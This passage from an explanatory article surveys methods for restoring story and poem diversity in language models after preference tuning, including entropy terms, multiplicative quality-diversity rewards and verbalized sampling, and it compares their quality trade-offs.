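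In that experiment, the model generated a random character's first name, birthplace and job. After ordinary preference tuning, in which the model kept generating new examples, an average of only 8.5% of answers were distinct across the three details. With the new method, the average was 54.1%, and the reward model's scores were slightly higher.

The most quoted result, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over ordinary preference tuning, is for lists of five keywords that a story might use, with quality 6.4% lower. When the untuned Llama 3.1 wrote one-paragraph stories from these keywords, the stories contained about 15% more distinct words than those from the ordinary method's keywords, and their scores were about 2% lower. Allowing the training pairs to come from a wider range of scores raised the gain in distinct words to 30%, but the loss of quality grew to about 7%. So a large increase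 in the variety of keywords can produce a much smaller increase in the variety of the finished stories, at least in wording.

Chung and colleagues compared the two methods on their own data. Their method produced more diversity, while Lanchantin and colleagues' method usually scored slightly higher on quality. Lanchantin and colleagues' way of choosing pairs also discards most of the responses, which matters more when people wrote them.

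### A separate setting for diversity

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does two jobs. It keeps the new model's stories plausible to the old one, and it keeps the new model's probabilities spread out. Slocum and colleagues separate them:

objective = average reward + α × spread − β × implausibility to the starting model

Spread is the entropy of the model's outputs, which is highest when many responses have similar probabilities. Setting α equal to β is equivalent to ordinary training, and raising α encourages more variety without pulling the model closer to its earlier behavior.

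Recall the case in which 60% of raters prefer the lighthouse, and a model that began with an even split ends up writing about it 98% of the time. The best policy under the new objective gives each story a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer it)^(1/α)

With α at 0.1, the lighthouse story still gets 98%. Its share falls to 88% at 0.2, 69% at 0.5, and 60% at 1, where it matches the raters. α works like a temperature for whole stories, so the most probable story stays the most probable and the sentences can stay coherent.

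Slocum and colleagues report that their method gained more diversity for a given loss of quality than raising the temperature of an ordinarily tuned model. With α at twice β, their stories no longer always named the doctor Amelia. But one published example introduces an estranged brother so confusingly that it's hard to tell who is missing whom. Quality also fell when they raised α too far, and their best results came well before the point of matching the raters' preferences. One of their main quality tests consists mostly of programming, business and software questions, so it is weak evidence about fiction.

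Entropy also ignores what the stories are about. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) make this point about solutions to reasoning problems in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, and it carries over easily to stories. Suppose a model can write either of two lighthouse stories that differ only in wording, or the washing-machine story. Entropy is highest when each has a one-third probability, so two-thirds of the outputs are lighthouse stories. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a penalty for the average similarity of two random outputs. If the lighthouse stories count as identical, that penalty is smallest when the model writes the washing-machine story half the time.

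### One reward for both

Reinforcement learning can put quality and diversity into a single reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses such a method as a comparison for its own:

reward = quality × diversity × deviation

Diversity compares a response with the model's other responses to the same prompt. The optional deviation term, the only one that comes close to measuring novelty, compares the response with a set of responses from a reference model.

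Because the reward multiplies quality by diversity, a response can't make up for failing at one by excelling at the other. Suppose a lighthouse story scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for diversity, and a page of gibberish scores 0.2 and 1. If the reward were the sum, both would get 1.2. With multiplication, the story gets 0.32 and the gibberish gets 0.2. A washing-machine story that scores 0.7 on both would get 0.49, more than either.

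*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) scores the variety of a group of responses with a determinant, a number computed from a table of how similar the responses are to each other. For two stories, it equals 1 − similarity². Identical stories score 0, stories with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and completely different stories score 1. Near-copies therefore score close to 0, however well the model writes them.

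*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* also trains a small Llama model with a diversity reward. At a temperature of 0.8, the trained model wrote more diverse stories than the ordinary version did at 1.2. Raising the temperature therefore isn't a substitute for this kind of training, at least for that model.

### Acting before preference tuning

It makes sense to work on supervised fine-tuning too, since it sometimes removes more variety than preference tuning does. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses annotations to keep the range of content close to the base model's. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity with the base model without lowering general knowledge and reasoning scores. That is a larger recovery than verbalized sampling achieved with poems, but the model was far smaller and the test was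 different.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a model to insert a special marker that makes the passage after it more like a base model's writing. The rest of the text keeps the polish of the tuned model. People rated the trained model's text more creative than that of ordinary tuned models in 70.3% of cases, and Sahu and colleagues report no loss of quality. This design seems promising for fiction, because a story may need only one strange turn.

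All these gains depend on how diversity is measured. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became more uniform under training designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively attributes this to training exploiting and amplifying preferences hidden in the data. A model could learn to write about varied subjects while still opening every story with the weather and ending it with quiet acceptance.

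### Can prompting repair the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is writing rather than training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can, to a considerable extent. The experiments behind these claims were quite different:

| | Karouzos and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters |
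| Change while writing | Switched off step-by-step reasoning | Asked for five responses with probabilities |
| Tasks | 15, including stories | Poems |
| Result | Almost no diversity returned | About two-thirds of the base model's diversity |

Karouzos and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their experiment supports. Unlike verbalized sampling, switching off the model's reasoning doesn't change the request, so the model still gives its usual answer.

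The two results are compatible if post-training narrows a model's default output more than its abilities. Tülu 3 could still write varied poems after preference tuning, but rarely did so unless the prompt asked for a range. Karouzos and colleagues would still be right that training causes the narrowing and that users can't avoid it with a plain request.

Zhang and colleagues may be only partly right. A third of the diversity didn't come back even in their favorable case, and smaller models gained less from the method, so a 7-billion-parameter Olmo might recover very little. A diversity score of 30% also doesn't show that the base model's poems have returned, since the model may have found other ways to vary. Running verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 versions, with the stories and measures Karouzos and colleagues used, would settle much of this.

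### Where to set the dial

Nearly all of these methods have an adjustable setting, whether it is the probability threshold in a prompt, the range of acceptable scores, or α. The researchers show what happens when they change it, but they mostly don't say what it should be set to, and a trade-off curve can't determine that.

One possible target is the level of variety in people's answers. Skobelev and colleagues moved models toward it by fine-tuning them on human answers. They also prove that a model's chance of giving two matching answers differs from the human chance by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. For whole stories, the divergence would probably be far above 1, which would make the bound useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway. Someone would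 also have to choose which people to match, since Reddit's hobby writers, *New Yorker* authors and greeting card writers vary by very different amounts.

The choice of raters matters at least as much, because every method that rewards "unusual but good" responses needs a way to decide which are good. Chung and colleagues used upvotes, which they admit are noisy. Half the stories had a score of 2 or less while the most popular had 23,079, and a decent story that few people saw would look like a bad one. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model, and Zhang and colleagues used Claude. If such judges mark stories down for being unfamiliar, the washing-machine story may never enter the pool from which the method selects unusual stories. In that case, diversity training can add variety only among stories the judges already accept.

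Methods for making the balance depend on the request are the least developed. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes one step toward this: a model identifies preference pairs whose preferred response is creative writing, and the researchers adjust the training signal only for those pairs. A factual answer in the voice of an alien biologist doesn't count as creative writing. This would avoid encouraging variety in answers to tax law questions, but it would treat a eulogy and an experimental poem alike, much as the task categories discussed earlier do.

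A developer could go further with prompting alone by adding a hidden request for unlikely responses when the user wants a slogan, but not when the user wants a eulogy. The model would have to recognize the occasion from a few words. A request for "something for my dad, he fixed elevators" could be for a retirement party or a funeral.
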